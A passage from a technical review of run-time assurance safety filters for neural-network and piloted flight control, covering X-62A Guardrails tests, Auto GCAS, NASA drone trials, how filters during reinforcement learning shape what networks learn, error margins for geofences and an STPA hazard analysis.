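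In some tests the aircraft lost speed rapidly. The constraints did not limit speed loss, and the filter's model has no equation for speed. Hard turns probably contributed, because the drag that comes from producing lift grows with the square of the load factor, and at 3.9 g it is about 15 times its value in straight flight at the same speed. A slower aircraft turns in less space, which helps near a fence. But the available lift falls with the square of the speed, so an aircraft that has lost 30 percent of its speed can pull only about half the load factor. Prolonged hard turning near the fence could therefore leave the aircraft too slow to fly the backup turn. The paper suggests limits on angle of attack and pitch angle for future versions.

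One successful run, the test with the fence and the floor, ended when the pilot took over about 40 seconds after Guardrails began to intervene. The published account describes the takeover simply as the end of the experiment.

Fourteen successes are also a small sample. If the test points were independent trials with the same chance of failure, 14 successes out of 14 would rule out only failure rates above about 19 percent, at 95 percent confidence. However, the team chose increasingly difficult test points rather than random ones, and a pass under deliberate attack is stronger evidence than a pass in routine flight. The developers also evaluated their own system, and Singletary heads a company, 3Laws, that turns this kind of research into products.

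### A pilot in the network's place

Replacing the pilot with a network makes no difference in the model, but it could on a real aircraft. A pilot's commands change fairly slowly, whereas a network could reverse its roll command at every control step. Whenever λ is below 1, the blending would pass on part of each reversal. Rapid reversals might excite the actuator behavior that the model omits and that caused the load factor overshoots.

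However, the pilots were told to break the limits, which a network trained to respect a geofence would rarely try to do. Some design compromises were also made only for the pilot's sake. The team accepted the bouncing near the floor to preserve the pilot's authority, and tuned the backup turn partly by how it felt. With a network in control, engineers could choose a sharper blending function and accept a more abrupt handover.

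### Small drones

Before the X-62A flights, members of the team had tried the same method on quadrotors with a box-shaped geofence. In an outdoor test, a quadrotor flying at over 100 km/h stopped without crossing a vertical fence. A human pilot supplied the desired commands in this test too. The backup maneuver brought the drone to rest inside the box and, if it was too close to a side, moved it inward. An airplane cannot use this maneuver, so the test supports the blending method and the speed of the onboard computation but provides little evidence about turning away from a fence.

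In *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection*, Dunlap, Hamilton and colleagues (2024) tested trained neural networks on quadrotors, which flew in an indoor cage and imitated a small spacecraft inspecting another. The networks had two hidden layers of 256 units, and reinforcement learning trained them without safety constraints. A quadratic-program filter enforced six barrier functions, which kept the spacecraft between 10 meters and 1 km from its target and limited its speed. In the main experiments, the team scaled distances down by a factor of 65, so the 10-meter limit corresponded to 15 centimeters in the cage.

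The team first ran each experiment in open loop, with the network and filter controlling a simulated spacecraft and the quadrotor only following the simulated path. The filter often intervened to enforce the speed limits. As a result, the spacecraft flew a slightly tighter orbit and did not inspect every point on the target, but it used less fuel.

A separate open-loop test replaced the network with a conventional controller that steered straight for a collision. The filter held the simulated spacecraft at the 10-meter limit. The quadrotor followed the simulated path imperfectly and strayed inside the limit, and the filter did not react because it did not receive the quadrotor's position.

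In the closed-loop tests, the network and the filter received the quadrotor's measured position and velocity. With the collision-seeking controller, both the simulated and the measured position now crossed the 10-meter limit. The spacecraft then settled close to the limit instead of continuing toward the target. This is expected, because the barrier condition requires recovery once the barrier is negative. When a network was in control, measurement noise made its thrust commands chatter, and the quadrotor drifted toward the cage wall with and without the spacecraft filter.

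A second RTA module, which used a model of the quadrotor itself, prevented a crash by keeping the drone away from the walls. A trained network has therefore flown with a filter that acts as a physical geofence, on a small drone in a cage with a precise motion-capture system. The filter under test performed worse than the one that protected the equipment. Dunlap and colleagues expect that minor improvements, such as barriers with a margin for disturbances, would ensure safety in all scenarios, but the experiments did not include them.

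### Auto GCAS

Auto GCAS, the F-16's ground collision avoidance system, has the longest service record of any RTA system. Its switching design is much simpler. The system compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital terrain map and, at the last moment, rolls the aircraft level and pulls up at 5 g. It does this whether the pilot is distracted, disoriented or unconscious, but the pilot can override it.

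Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that one series of F-16 tests, flown before the system entered service, included about 1,600 automatic recoveries over 141 flight hours. The recoveries outnumber the Guardrails test points by more than a hundred to one. The magazine also reported that the Air Force began installing the system in September 2014 and that it saved two pilots' lives within four months.

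Lockheed Martin, the manufacturer, reports on its *Auto GCAS* page that the system has saved 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. The Air Force Research Laboratory, which helped develop the system, reports 12 pilots and 11 aircraft in *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*. Neither page dates its count, so the two may differ only by one recent save.

These counts consist of individual incidents that investigators reconstructed afterward. In one case described by Air Combat Command, a student lost consciousness in flight, and a colleague watched the jet pull out of a steep descent. The colleague did not know whether Auto GCAS or the student had recovered the jet until the head-up display recording showed which it was.

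The number of saves alone does not give a success rate, which also depends on how many crashes the system failed to prevent. AFRL says that Auto GCAS can prevent 98 percent of F-16 deaths from flying into the ground, but that figure describes its capability rather than its results in service. Its many years in service do show that an automatic system can save lives by taking control of a fighter from its pilot.

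Militaries are still adopting Auto GCAS. The F-35 received the system in 2019. Taipei Times' *F-16 collision avoidance upgrade to begin in July* (2026) reports that Taiwan planned to start updating the software on its F-16Vs in July 2026 and to equip the whole fleet before the end of 2028. Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reports that the US Navy will install it on its Super Hornets and Growlers.

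Auto GCAS has an easier task than a geofencing filter for a network. The ground does not move, one recovery maneuver works almost everywhere, and an F-16 should rarely be seconds from hitting the ground, so an abrupt intervention causes little disruption. An aircraft flown by a network on a border patrol would constantly reach its geofence, so abrupt interventions would be more disruptive.

### Avoiding other aircraft

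The same developers built a counterpart for midair collisions, Auto ACAS. AFRL says these collisions account for about 24 percent of F-16 losses, second only to collisions with the ground. The developers then combined the two systems as Auto ICAS, which passed a flight test program in 2017. Auto ICAS tracks other aircraft and maneuvers at the last possible instant, so pilots can still practice close-in dogfighting.

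Before the summer of 2022, the obstacle to fielding the system was its data link. The aircraft have to exchange their positions, speeds and altitudes quickly over an encrypted connection, and the link that the developers used for testing was unsuitable for service. AFRL planned to test the system on the F-35 that summer and expected the same obstacle there. The exchange of data makes an intruder's movements easier to predict, but only when the intruder takes part in it.

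NASA, DARPA (the US military's research agency) and the helicopter maker Sikorsky finished another series of tests in October 2023. *Detect and Avoid and Collision Avoidance Flight Test Results with ACAS Xr* (Rorie and Smith, 2024) describes flights with a modified S-76B helicopter and a second crewed rotorcraft. According to Aerospace America, the collision avoidance software worked, and an intermediate layer of software let it take control of the S-76 at the appropriate time. These results apply only partly to jets, because helicopters can slow down and hover.

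### NASA's tests of RTA functions

NASA's Langley Research Center flew a broader RTA system on an eight-rotor drone (Ancel, Moore and colleagues, *Testing a Run-Time Assurance Framework Coupled with Integrated Risk Mitigation Capabilities*). The drone followed waypoints under an ordinary commercial autopilot, with no neural network. A separate computer monitored the battery, the radio link, satellite navigation, the distance to buildings and the people below. When it detected a hazard, it made the autopilot hover, fly to an assigned landing point or land immediately.

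The geofence was a triangle with sides of about 600 meters. A monitor called SAFEGUARD continuously calculated the path the drone would take if it lost all power and fell. If that path crossed the boundary, the monitor commanded an immediate landing. A geofence monitor for an airplane could work the same way, but it would calculate a long glide instead of a fall.

The team first made 61 flights between August 2021 and July 2022 in which the computer only logged the actions it would have taken. In 54 more flights, from July 2022 to October 2023, the computer took the actions it chose. Logging first is an easy way to find false alarms and wrong decisions, and it would work equally well for a filter for a neural network.

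The second phase also tested simultaneous hazards. On one flight, the drone came close to a building while it approached a dense crowd. The system used a fixed ranking that put landing above hovering, so it sent the drone to its landing point and did not act on the proximity alert. On another flight, the autopilot's own response to a weak radio signal took effect before the RTA system had acted. Ancel and colleagues list coordinating independent safety functions on the same vehicle as a topic for further work.

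The buildings, the crowds and the strong wind assumed in the risk calculation existed only in software. In the flights the paper analyzes, the system chose the right response in time. But a pilot took over after each change of mode and flew the drone past the hazard, so the flights did not test whether the response would have kept the drone safe to the end. According to the paper, testing with virtual obstacles fell short of full validation.

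NASA's Armstrong center, which had worked on Auto GCAS, took a similar approach for a 115-pound drone called the HQ-90. In *Leveraging ASTM Industry Standard F3269-17*, Hook and Skoog present a design with separate monitors for the ground, other aircraft and a geofence. When several monitors request a maneuver, a component called the "moral compass" selects the one meant to avoid the most serious consequences. Hook and Skoog argue that several simple monitors are more robust and easier to verify than one complex monitor. Guardrails, by contrast, merges all its constraints into a single number. The HQ-90 material gives no flight results.

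### Neural networks on the X-62A

Learned controllers have flown the X-62A since December 2022, when they made 12 flights in 16 days. AFRL says some fought simulated opponents beyond visual range and others fought simulated dogfights, while staying within the boundaries of the real airspace. AFRL does not say whether the controllers had learned to respect these boundaries or a separate module enforced them. The aircraft also has a safety trip system that disconnects an experimental controller at preset limits. An official involved in the program credited this system with letting engineers change a controller and fly it again within hours.

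Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, describes dogfights in 2023 against a real, crewed F-16, at the end of a series of 21 test flights. The team began with defensive maneuvers and moved on to nose-to-nose passes, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they were little more than a second apart. Safety pilots on board could disengage the controller but never had to use the safety switch during the dogfights.

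A second program, Have Remy, trained controllers to evade missiles. SlashGear's *How The US Air Force Is Training Its Missile-Dodging AI 'Pilots'* reports that pilots took off, used a tablet computer to hand control to the software, and stood by to take it back.

In the most recent flights, a series called HAVE HEAT that ended in April 2026, the software located a crewed T-38 jet with an infrared sensor and steered the X-62A to intercept it. In the earlier dogfights, people had locked onto the targets. *AI-Driven X-62 Intercepts Crewed Jets in Test*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that Lockheed Martin counted 27 intercepts in eight flights and that more elaborate tests will resume in early 2027.

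These flights show that learned controllers can fly a fighter close to another aircraft under supervision. They are weak evidence about RTA filters, because the announcements of the dogfights and of HAVE HEAT mention no filter between the controller and the flight controls. There may have been one, since press releases often omit such details. The announcements do describe a switch, triggered automatically or by a pilot, that disengages the controller entirely.

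### Putting the parts together

In a full test, a neural network would fly a full-size airplane while a filter enforced a geofence and separation from an intruder aircraft. Each program below included some of these elements.

| Program | Source of the desired command | Protection | What it protected against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrails, 2024 | Human pilot | Blending filter | Geofence, altitude and load factor limits |
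| Auto GCAS, in service since 2014 | Human pilot | Switch to a pull-up | Ground |
| X-62A dogfights, 2023 | Learned controller | Safety pilots who could disengage it | Any danger the pilots recognized |
| HAVE HOLIDAYS, 2026 | Autonomous agent from an outside supplier | "Enhanced safety rules" | Operational limits set by the user |

HAVE HOLIDAYS, which the Test Pilot School ran alongside HAVE HEAT in April 2026, comes closest to such a test. Kohler reports in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* that the team put the outside agent on the X-62A and tested rules to prevent autonomous vehicles from violating the limits. These rules could amount to a geofence and a filter, but the announcement does not specify the limits or whether the rules adjusted commands or cut the agent off. It also does not identify the agent as a neural network or give any results.

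Molnar and colleagues tested the parts in separate runs, even in simulation. The runs with both an intruder and a geofence used an ordinary flight controller, and the run with a trained network had only an intruder. Hobbs and colleagues analyzed a hypothetical test, Have Leash, that would combine all the parts in one flight.

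## Does the filter change what the network learns?

The filter changes what the network learns if it runs during training. Engineers can train a network without a filter and add one before the flight, as Dunlap and colleagues did with their spacecraft inspection networks. The filter then changes where the vehicle goes but not what the network has learned. If engineers instead pass every training command through the filter, the network learns to control the aircraft and the filter as one system. This often improves performance with the filter on, but the network may come to rely on the filter and fly dangerously without it.

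The safety proof holds for any desired command, so it still holds if the network learns to rely on the filter. But if the filter fails, someone switches it off or its model is wrong, a network that relies on it provides no second layer of protection.

### Which command gets the credit

The algorithm learns from a record of each training step, which includes the command. With a filter in the loop, there are two commands that it could record. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes four ways to make the record:

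- the desired command, with the reward that the safe command earned
- the same, minus a penalty whenever the filter intervened
- the safe command, with the reward it earned
- two records for each intervention, one with the penalized desired command and one with the safe command

The best choice depends partly on the algorithm. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is on-policy, meaning that it learns only from commands that the latest version of the network chose. Recording the safe command breaks this requirement. Soft actor-critic (SAC) is off-policy and can learn from commands from other sources.

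The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends training the critic on the safe command, because otherwise the critic attributes results to commands the vehicle never carried out. This is good advice for SAC, whose critic estimates the value of individual commands, but standard PPO does not have this problem because its critic estimates only the value of states.

### How a network learns to rely on correction

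Suppose a network chooses how fast to approach a target near a fence. The filter caps the speed at 2, in arbitrary units, and the reward equals the speed actually flown. The network then earns 2 whether it commands a speed of 2, 3 or 10. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) calls this action aliasing. The filter turns many unsafe commands into the same safe command, so they earn the same reward however unsafe they were.

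The problem gets worse because the training algorithm randomly varies the network's commands to find out which work best. If the desired speed averages 2 with a standard deviation of 1, half of the attempts fall below the cap, and the average reward is only 1.60. If the average rises to 4, almost every attempt reaches the cap, and the average reward rises to 1.99. Training therefore pushes the desired speed past the cap, and with the filter off, the aircraft would fly at twice the safe speed.

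A penalty can reverse this. The table shows the average reward after subtracting a penalty proportional to the square of the correction.

| Average desired speed | No penalty | Penalty weight 0.1 | Penalty weight 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| 1.8 | 1.49 | 1.46 | 1.13 |
| 3 | 1.92 | 1.72 | −0.01 |
| 4 | 1.99 | 1.49 | −3.00 |

With a weight of 1, the best average is about 1.8, just inside the limit. With a weight of 0.1, it is about 2.9, so the network still learns to output commands that are too large.

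In *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024), Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig found the same pattern with PPO on a simulated quadrotor. The drone had to follow a figure eight slightly larger than the space it was allowed to use, so good tracking conflicted with the filter. The filter planned 20 steps ahead to check that a safe path existed. Networks trained with the filter also started every training run from a state it had certified as safe. The scores below measure only tracking and have a maximum of 250.

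| Training | Score, filter on | Score, filter off |
|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200 | 222 |
| No filter, violation penalty 0.1 | 210 | 222 |
| Filter, correction penalty 0.1 | 213 | 11 |
| Filter, correction penalty 1 | 214 | 31 |
| Filter, correction penalty 10 | 211 | 211 |
| Filter, correction penalty 100 | 202 | 202 |

With weak penalties, the networks flew best with the filter on and could hardly fly without it. A penalty of 10 removed the gap between performance with and without the filter, but scores were about 2 percent below the best. Even then, the networks still relied somewhat on the filter, because every one of them broke some limits when it was off.

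### 880 networks, with and without RTA

Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) ran the largest of these comparisons in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*. They trained 880 networks, ten for each combination of task, algorithm, training method and RTA design, and tested each network 100 times with RTA and 100 times without it.

One task was to keep a pendulum within 1 radian (57 degrees) of upright, and the others were to dock one spacecraft with another in two or three dimensions. The docking spacecraft started 100 to 150 meters away and had to come within 20 meters at no more than 0.2 m/s. RTA enforced a speed limit that fell from about 0.5 m/s at 150 meters to 0.24 m/s at 20 meters.

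The results below are for PPO on the two-dimensional docking task, with a quadratic-program filter like the one described earlier. The last two columns give the average number of affected steps divided by the average length of a run.

| Training | Docked, filter on | Docked, filter off | Steps with intervention, filter on | Steps over a limit, filter off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 61% | 37% | 65% | 44% |
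| No filter, violations penalized | 68% | 69% | 17% | 0.2% |
| Filter, no penalty | 96% | 23% | 88% | 92% |
| Filter, interventions penalized | 93% | 80% | 39% | 39% |
| Filter, credited with safe command | 0% | 0% | 100% | 99% |

Networks trained without a penalty learned to go too fast and let the filter slow them down. Networks trained with a penalty still docked in 80 percent of runs after the filter was switched off, but they exceeded a limit in 39 percent of steps, so task success alone can hide a network's reliance on the filter to stay within limits.

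The penalty may have been too small. Each intervention reduced the reward by 0.001, while each step over the speed limit reduced it by at least 0.1 for the networks without a filter. Hamilton and colleagues left the effect of penalty size to future work, but the later quadrotor results suggest that the effect is large. The type of RTA also mattered, since the same small penalty was enough with a design that switched to a backup controller at the last moment. When tested without RTA, those networks docked in 89 percent of runs and exceeded a limit in only about one step per run.

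PPO failed badly when training credited the safe command. On the pendulum task, PPO networks trained this way lasted an average of 65 of the 200 steps when run without RTA. SAC networks trained the same way kept the pendulum up, as expected, since SAC, unlike PPO, is an off-policy algorithm.

Hamilton and colleagues conclude that networks sometimes come to rely on RTA, depending partly on the random seed used in training. They rank the methods mainly by performance with RTA off. By that standard, the best method is to train without RTA and penalize violations. If training itself has to be safe, they recommend using RTA and penalizing interventions.

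If an aircraft will always fly with a filter, its network should be judged with the filter on. In six of the eight docking comparisons made with RTA on, PPO networks trained with RTA and penalized for interventions docked more often than those trained without RTA and penalized for violations. But the results vary a lot between batches. The type of RTA should not affect networks trained without it, yet their success in two dimensions with RTA off ranged from 68 to 93 percent across the four batches. Differences of 20 percentage points may therefore be due to chance.

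The study has weaker evidence that RTA helps PPO more than it helps SAC. SAC rarely learned to dock with any method, partly because the task's designers had chosen the rewards for PPO.

### Does training through the filter cost performance?

In principle, the filter does not have to change what the network learns. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* for a perfect filter, which intervenes only when a command would take the system out of the largest control invariant set. This filter never alters the commands of a controller that is always safe, so that controller is still available to the learner. Every other controller becomes safe once filtered. The best result with the filter therefore equals the best that any safe controller could achieve.

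The proof requires training to start in the safe set, the dynamics and the filter to stay the same over time, and the learning algorithm to converge. It also requires the same filter in training and in use. On this view, the network's reliance on the filter is not a defect, because the network will never fly without it.

Barrier filters are not perfect in this sense, and training cannot recover the performance lost to their early interventions. A network can still learn the best behavior that such a filter permits. But if engineers later widen a fence buffer or change γ, the network will be running with a filter it did not train with. The safety proof will still hold, but the network may perform worse.

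Blending is a harder case because the filter also changes safe commands. In the earlier example with 250 meters of room left, the backup commands 2 g and its share of the blend is 0.29. To get 1 g after blending, the network would have to command 0.59 g, and training through the filter would reward it for doing so. If Guardrails were then switched off, the aircraft would start to drop.

Oh and colleagues trained networks to drive a simulated car to a goal or around a circle without hitting walls or pillars. With a filter that simulated a fallback maneuver before accepting each command, the car had no violations during training. Its final scores matched or exceeded those of networks trained without a filter. The car could always make itself safe by stopping, which an airplane cannot do in flight.

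Several later studies also train the network with the filter active. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025), a network learning to control a drifting car needed fewer corrections as training went on, and it learned faster than without the filter. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) uses the same filter in training and deployment so that robots playing a competitive game learn tactics that avoid unnecessary overrides. *FAITH* (2026) adds no safety term to the task reward and leaves the network to adapt to the filter's interventions.

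*Learning When to Act* (2026) tested controllers for a pendulum, a cart-pole and a quadrotor without RTA. The controllers were supposed to go as long as possible between control updates, and without RTA the average interval was 21 to 46 percent shorter. The test removed the override and the penalty together, so it does not show which helped.

None of these comparisons involved a fixed-wing aircraft. Action aliasing should carry over because it results from the projection, regardless of the vehicle, but the success rates and the best penalty weights probably will not. A docking spacecraft that RTA slows down is still on course for its target, whereas an aircraft that has to turn away from a geofence needs a new plan.

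### When the filter keeps intervening

A network trained without a filter learns from the situations its own commands lead to. Frequent corrections from a filter take the aircraft into other situations, where the network's commands may make little sense. In the quadrotor study, networks trained without any penalty scored 10 percent lower when the filter was added after training.

The loss can be far greater. In one of Hamilton and colleagues' three-dimensional docking setups, the filter intervened at every step. Networks trained without the filter, but penalized for violations, docked in 80 percent of runs with it off and 3 percent with it on. With the filter on, three groups of networks trained in different ways had identical average scores and run lengths, which suggests the filter alone determined the path.

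An airplane can also get stuck along a fence. Suppose it is flying at 160 m/s with a fence 500 meters to its left, and its waypoint is 2 km behind it and 200 meters from the fence. A network trained without fences commands the shorter turn, to the left. There isn't enough room for that turn, so the filter stops it and the aircraft ends up flying parallel to the fence. The waypoint is still behind it on the left, so the network keeps commanding a left turn while the aircraft flies farther away. A right turn would solve the problem, and a network trained with the filter could learn to make one because flying away from the waypoint would reduce its reward.

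*Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (2026) describes this kind of drift in general terms, explaining that because the filter prioritizes safety over the task, constant correction can take a vehicle far from its intended path.

The safe command may also chatter if the network keeps pushing against a limit, much as the X-62A bounced above its altitude floor. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues measure chatter by how fast the commands change over a whole flight. With the filter on, chatter was 16.4 for networks trained with neither filter nor penalty, 7.5 for those trained with the filter and a penalty of 1, and 3.0 for those trained with the filter and a penalty of 100. But it was also only 3.2 for networks trained with a violation penalty of 1 and no filter, so most of the improvement seems to come from the penalty.

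### Measuring and reducing intervention

The usual measures are the intervention rate (the share of steps in which the filter changes the command), the average size of the correction, and task success. A high intervention rate can be harmless. In the two-dimensional docking results, the filter changed 17 percent of the commands from networks that had learned to respect the limits on their own, with almost no effect on how often they docked. Testing the network both with and without the filter shows how much it relies on the filter, and the test without the filter should count violations as well as successes.

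Penalizing corrections is the simplest remedy and the one with the most evidence. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues also tried it on a real quadrotor, the Crazyflie, with five flights per training method. Networks trained with the filter and a correction penalty of 1 scored 316 out of 375, compared with 264 for networks trained with neither. But networks trained without the filter and with a violation penalty scored 312. Speed was a stronger reason to train with the filter. In simulation, the filter made each training step take about five times as long, but networks trained with both filtering and safe starting states reached 80 percent of their final score ten times faster.

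The 2026 imitation-learning study avoids choosing a penalty weight by alternating between steps that improve the network's performance and blocks of steps that train it to reproduce the corrected commands. The network learns from a fixed set of recorded examples, so the study does not address how corrections change the states an aircraft encounters.

Another remedy, action masking, rescales the network's output so that the network can only choose permitted commands. If the filter permits roll rates up to 20 degrees per second instead of the usual 90, an output that would have commanded 45 degrees per second now commands 10. No two outputs lead to the same command, which removes the aliasing. However, the version in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* requires the permitted range to have the same center as the full range. Near a fence, the permitted range might run from 90 degrees per second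 away from the fence to 20 toward it. The method would shrink this to 20 in both directions, and the network could no longer roll quickly away from the fence.

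## What can go wrong when the filter works as designed?

A safety filter can compute every command correctly and still let the aircraft cross the geofence, because the safety proof applies to a model with perfect information. A real flight can differ from that model in at least six ways.

The filter's model may not match the aircraft. On the X-62A, a simplified model of how the load factor responds allowed small overshoots. That model and the one Molnar and colleagues used both set the angle of attack and the sideslip to zero. Singletary and colleagues defend simple models by citing robotics research in which filters built on much simpler models kept drones, four-legged robots and hopping robots safe. Their argument is reasonable as long as the machine closely follows the commands computed from the simple model, which an airplane close to a stall does not do.

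The aircraft's reported state may be wrong. If the aircraft approaches a fence at 45 degrees, a heading error of 2 degrees changes the calculated space required for its turn by about 38 meters. An error in its reported distance from the fence changes the calculated margin by the same amount as the error.

The proofs for the continuous-time filters also assume that the filter acts at every instant, but real software computes a command and holds it until the next update. At 160 m/s, the aircraft moves 3.2 meters between updates if the filter runs 50 times per second, and 160 meters if it runs once per second.

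An intruder may not move as predicted. This is a minor problem in Have Leash, the hypothetical formation flight test, because the lead aircraft flies a maneuver planned before the flight, but a stranger's aircraft could maneuver unexpectedly.

The fence may be in the wrong place. One minute of latitude is about 1,850 meters, so a single mistyped digit can move a corner of the fence by nearly two kilometers. The filter would correctly enforce the misplaced fence and log no violation.

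Finally, the aircraft may start outside the safe set. This can happen mid-flight if the crew switches the filter off, then back on when the aircraft is already too close to the fence.

### A margin budget

The table shows how much extra room some of these errors require when an aircraft flies straight at a fence at 160 m/s and escapes with a level turn at 60 degrees of bank. With no errors and instant banking, the turn needs 1,507 meters.

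| Departure from the model | Extra room |
|---|---|
| Wind of 20 m/s toward the fence | 308 m |
| Airspeed 5 percent above the measured value | 154 m |
| Bank angle of 58 degrees instead of 60 | 124 m |
| Delay of 0.5 seconds | 80 m |
| Position error of 10 meters | 10 m |
| 50 updates per second | 3 m |

The wind would carry the aircraft 600 meters over a 30-second half-turn. Only about half of that drift affects how close the aircraft gets to the fence, because it is closest after 16 seconds and then moves away.

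The rows add up to about 680 meters. If all the errors occur together, the aircraft needs about 750 meters, because a faster and wider turn also gives the wind more time to act. In a square with 10 km sides, a strip that wide along the fences covers 28 percent of the area. The aircraft could still fly parallel to the fence inside the strip, but it could not safely enter the strip while heading straight at the fence.

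The six errors may rarely peak at the same moment, and if they were independent and random, the usual statistical method of combining them would give about 375 meters. With that figure, engineers could claim only that the aircraft will stay inside the fence with some probability, not that it is guaranteed to.

### Robust conditions and what they cost

A robust barrier condition puts the margin into the filter itself. Suppose a disturbance can change the state at a rate of at most W. The condition becomes

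ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x)) + ‖∇h(x)‖W

where ḣ is the rate of change without the disturbance. In the worst case, the disturbance pushes in the direction that lowers h fastest, which reduces the true rate by ‖∇h‖W. The extra term covers exactly this loss.

For example, suppose a filter limits how fast an aircraft flies toward a fence, with γ = 0.1 per second, and is designed for winds of up to 20 m/s. At a distance of d meters, the permitted closing speed through the air is 0.1d − 20 m/s, which reaches zero 200 meters from the fence. The aircraft needs that margin when a 20 m/s wind blows toward the fence, but the filter keeps it 200 meters away even on a calm day.

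Input-to-state safety is a weaker guarantee that bounds how far a disturbance can push the aircraft out of the safe set. The σ term in Molnar and colleagues' velocity filter comes from this guarantee. With σ = 3 m/s, the aircraft stops approaching 30 meters from the fence in calm air, but an unmodeled wind of 20 m/s could push it up to 170 meters past the fence. These distances add up to the 200 meters that the robust condition reserves, so the designer is choosing how much of that distance to place on each side of the fence. The advantage of input-to-state safety is that the designer does not need to know the largest disturbance in advance, and a stronger wind than expected causes a larger violation without invalidating the guarantee.

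A sampled-data barrier condition covers the time between updates by requiring the command at each update to satisfy the barrier condition with some surplus. If the surplus can shrink by at most L per second while the command stays constant, and updates are Δ seconds apart, a surplus of LΔ is enough to keep the barrier condition satisfied until the next update.

In the earlier braking example, where the speed is at most 100 m/s and the aircraft doesn't accelerate toward the fence, the surplus shrinks by at most 10 m/s each second. At 50 updates per second, the filter needs a surplus of 0.2 m/s and starts braking 2 meters earlier, compared with 100 meters earlier at one update per second. Sampling therefore makes little difference for a fast filter, but it could matter for one that takes a second to simulate its backup maneuvers.

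A known delay is also fairly easy to handle. The module can use the commands already on their way to the aircraft to predict its state half a second ahead, and filter the next command for that state. This removes most of the 80 meters in the table, leaving only the prediction error. An unknown or varying delay still needs a margin.

### Backup maneuvers in wind

Wind is harder to handle when the filter relies on a simulated backup maneuver, because the prediction error grows along the path. *Disturbance-Robust Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2024) derives safety conditions for a region around the simulated path that contains every path the disturbance could produce. The method also requires a backup controller that keeps the aircraft in its backup set under any disturbance up to the assumed bound.

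A backup controller that flies an ordinary loiter circle can't keep the aircraft inside a geofence indefinitely in a steady wind. At 160 m/s and 60 degrees of bank, one circle takes 59 seconds. A 20 m/s wind carries the circle about 1.2 km in that time, so an aircraft circling just inside a fence will eventually cross it. The backup controller has to correct for the wind by varying the bank angle. To hold a fixed circle over the ground in that wind without banking more than 60 degrees, the aircraft needs a radius of about 1.9 km instead of 1.5 km.

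The size of the region around the path depends heavily on how carefully someone calculates it. A standard general bound on the gap between the disturbed and undisturbed paths after τ seconds is

(W/L)(e^(Lτ) − 1)

Here L limits how fast two nearby paths can separate. With W = 20 m/s and L = 0.1 per second, the bound is 3.8 km after 30 seconds, more than six times the 600 meters that a steady wind can move the aircraft. A designer who used the general bound would give up several kilometers of airspace that the wind doesn't require. A bound that accounts for steady wind only shifting the path would be much tighter.

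Measuring the disturbance also lets the filter reserve less airspace. *Uncertainty Estimators for Robust Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2025) adds an estimator that narrows the bound on the disturbance during flight. If the uncertainty about the wind fell from 20 to 5 m/s in the velocity-filter example, the reserve would shrink from 200 to 50 meters. An aircraft can estimate a steady wind by comparing its velocity through the air with its velocity over the ground. But the ground velocity often comes from satellite navigation, so a navigation fault could corrupt both the position estimate and the wind correction.

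### The hazard analysis of Have Leash

Margins help only with errors that someone has anticipated. Hobbs and colleagues looked for unanticipated ones by analyzing Have Leash before anyone built the system. In Have Leash, a neural network would fly a wingman into formation with a crewed lead aircraft. The wingman would be the X-62A or a modified Learjet with a safety pilot on board.

An earlier program, Have Raider, also tested autonomous formation flying on the X-62A's airframe, but with a conventional controller. In those tests, the automatic collision avoidance system only recorded when it would have intervened, and the safety pilot was the main protection. Have Leash would allow the RTA module to intervene.

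Systems Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) treats accidents as failures of control, so it suits systems that can be dangerous even when every part works as specified.

1. List the unacceptable losses and the hazards that can lead to them.
2. Draw the control structure, which shows who or what sends commands and information to whom.
3. For each signal, ask whether it could be unsafe to send it, not to send it, to send it too early or late, or to continue it for too long or too short a time. Each yes is an unsafe control action.
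4. Find scenarios that could cause each unsafe control action, and write requirements to prevent them.

The losses are death or injury, damage on the ground, damage to an aircraft, the consequences of entering prohibited airspace, and a failed mission. Hobbs and colleagues trace them to six hazards: losing separation from aircraft or terrain, losing control, leaving the permitted airspace, maneuvering too aggressively, losing test data, and failing to carry out planned operations. The RTA module's two constraints address parts of only two of these hazards.

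The ground station is at the top of the control structure, followed by the lead aircraft and then the wingman. Inside the wingman, a control selector passes either the RTA module's safe command or the pilot's command to the aircraft, and a separate envelope monitor operates the selector. The aircraft sends its own and the lead's position reports to the network, the RTA module, the monitor and the crew.

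The table gives some of the unsafe control actions, with one possible cause of each.

| Unsafe control action | Possible cause | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| The network commands a loss of separation | Training ignored the safety constraints | Penalize unsafe behavior in training, use the RTA module in training, or both |
| The RTA module sends an unsafe command | The angle of attack is outside the module's design range | Design the module for every state the envelope monitor permits |
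| The RTA module sends an unsafe command | The module and the selector use different units | Use the units and format that the selector expects |
| The RTA module sends its command too late | The calculation overruns its time slot | Finish within part of the slot |
| The RTA module sends no command when one is needed | No safe command exists | Alert the pilot |
| The lead sends a wrong position | A sensor fails or the data are corrupt | Check the report on both aircraft and have a contingency plan |

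The units example shows how a correct filter can produce a dangerous result. A speed of 160 m/s is 525 feet per second. If the selector reads 525 as knots, it requests 270 m/s. At the same bank angle, the turn radius would be almost three times as large as the filter calculated.

Timing errors are just as easy to overlook. If the lead's clock is half a second off, the wingman may place the lead 80 meters from its true position at 160 m/s, even though every sensor is accurate. Hobbs and colleagues therefore require synchronized clocks, and require the lead to sample all parts of its position report at the same time. With an accurate timestamp, the wingman can correct for a late report by moving the lead's reported position forward along its last known velocity. If the lead unexpectedly turned at 60 degrees of bank for half a second, the corrected position would be off by only about 2 meters.

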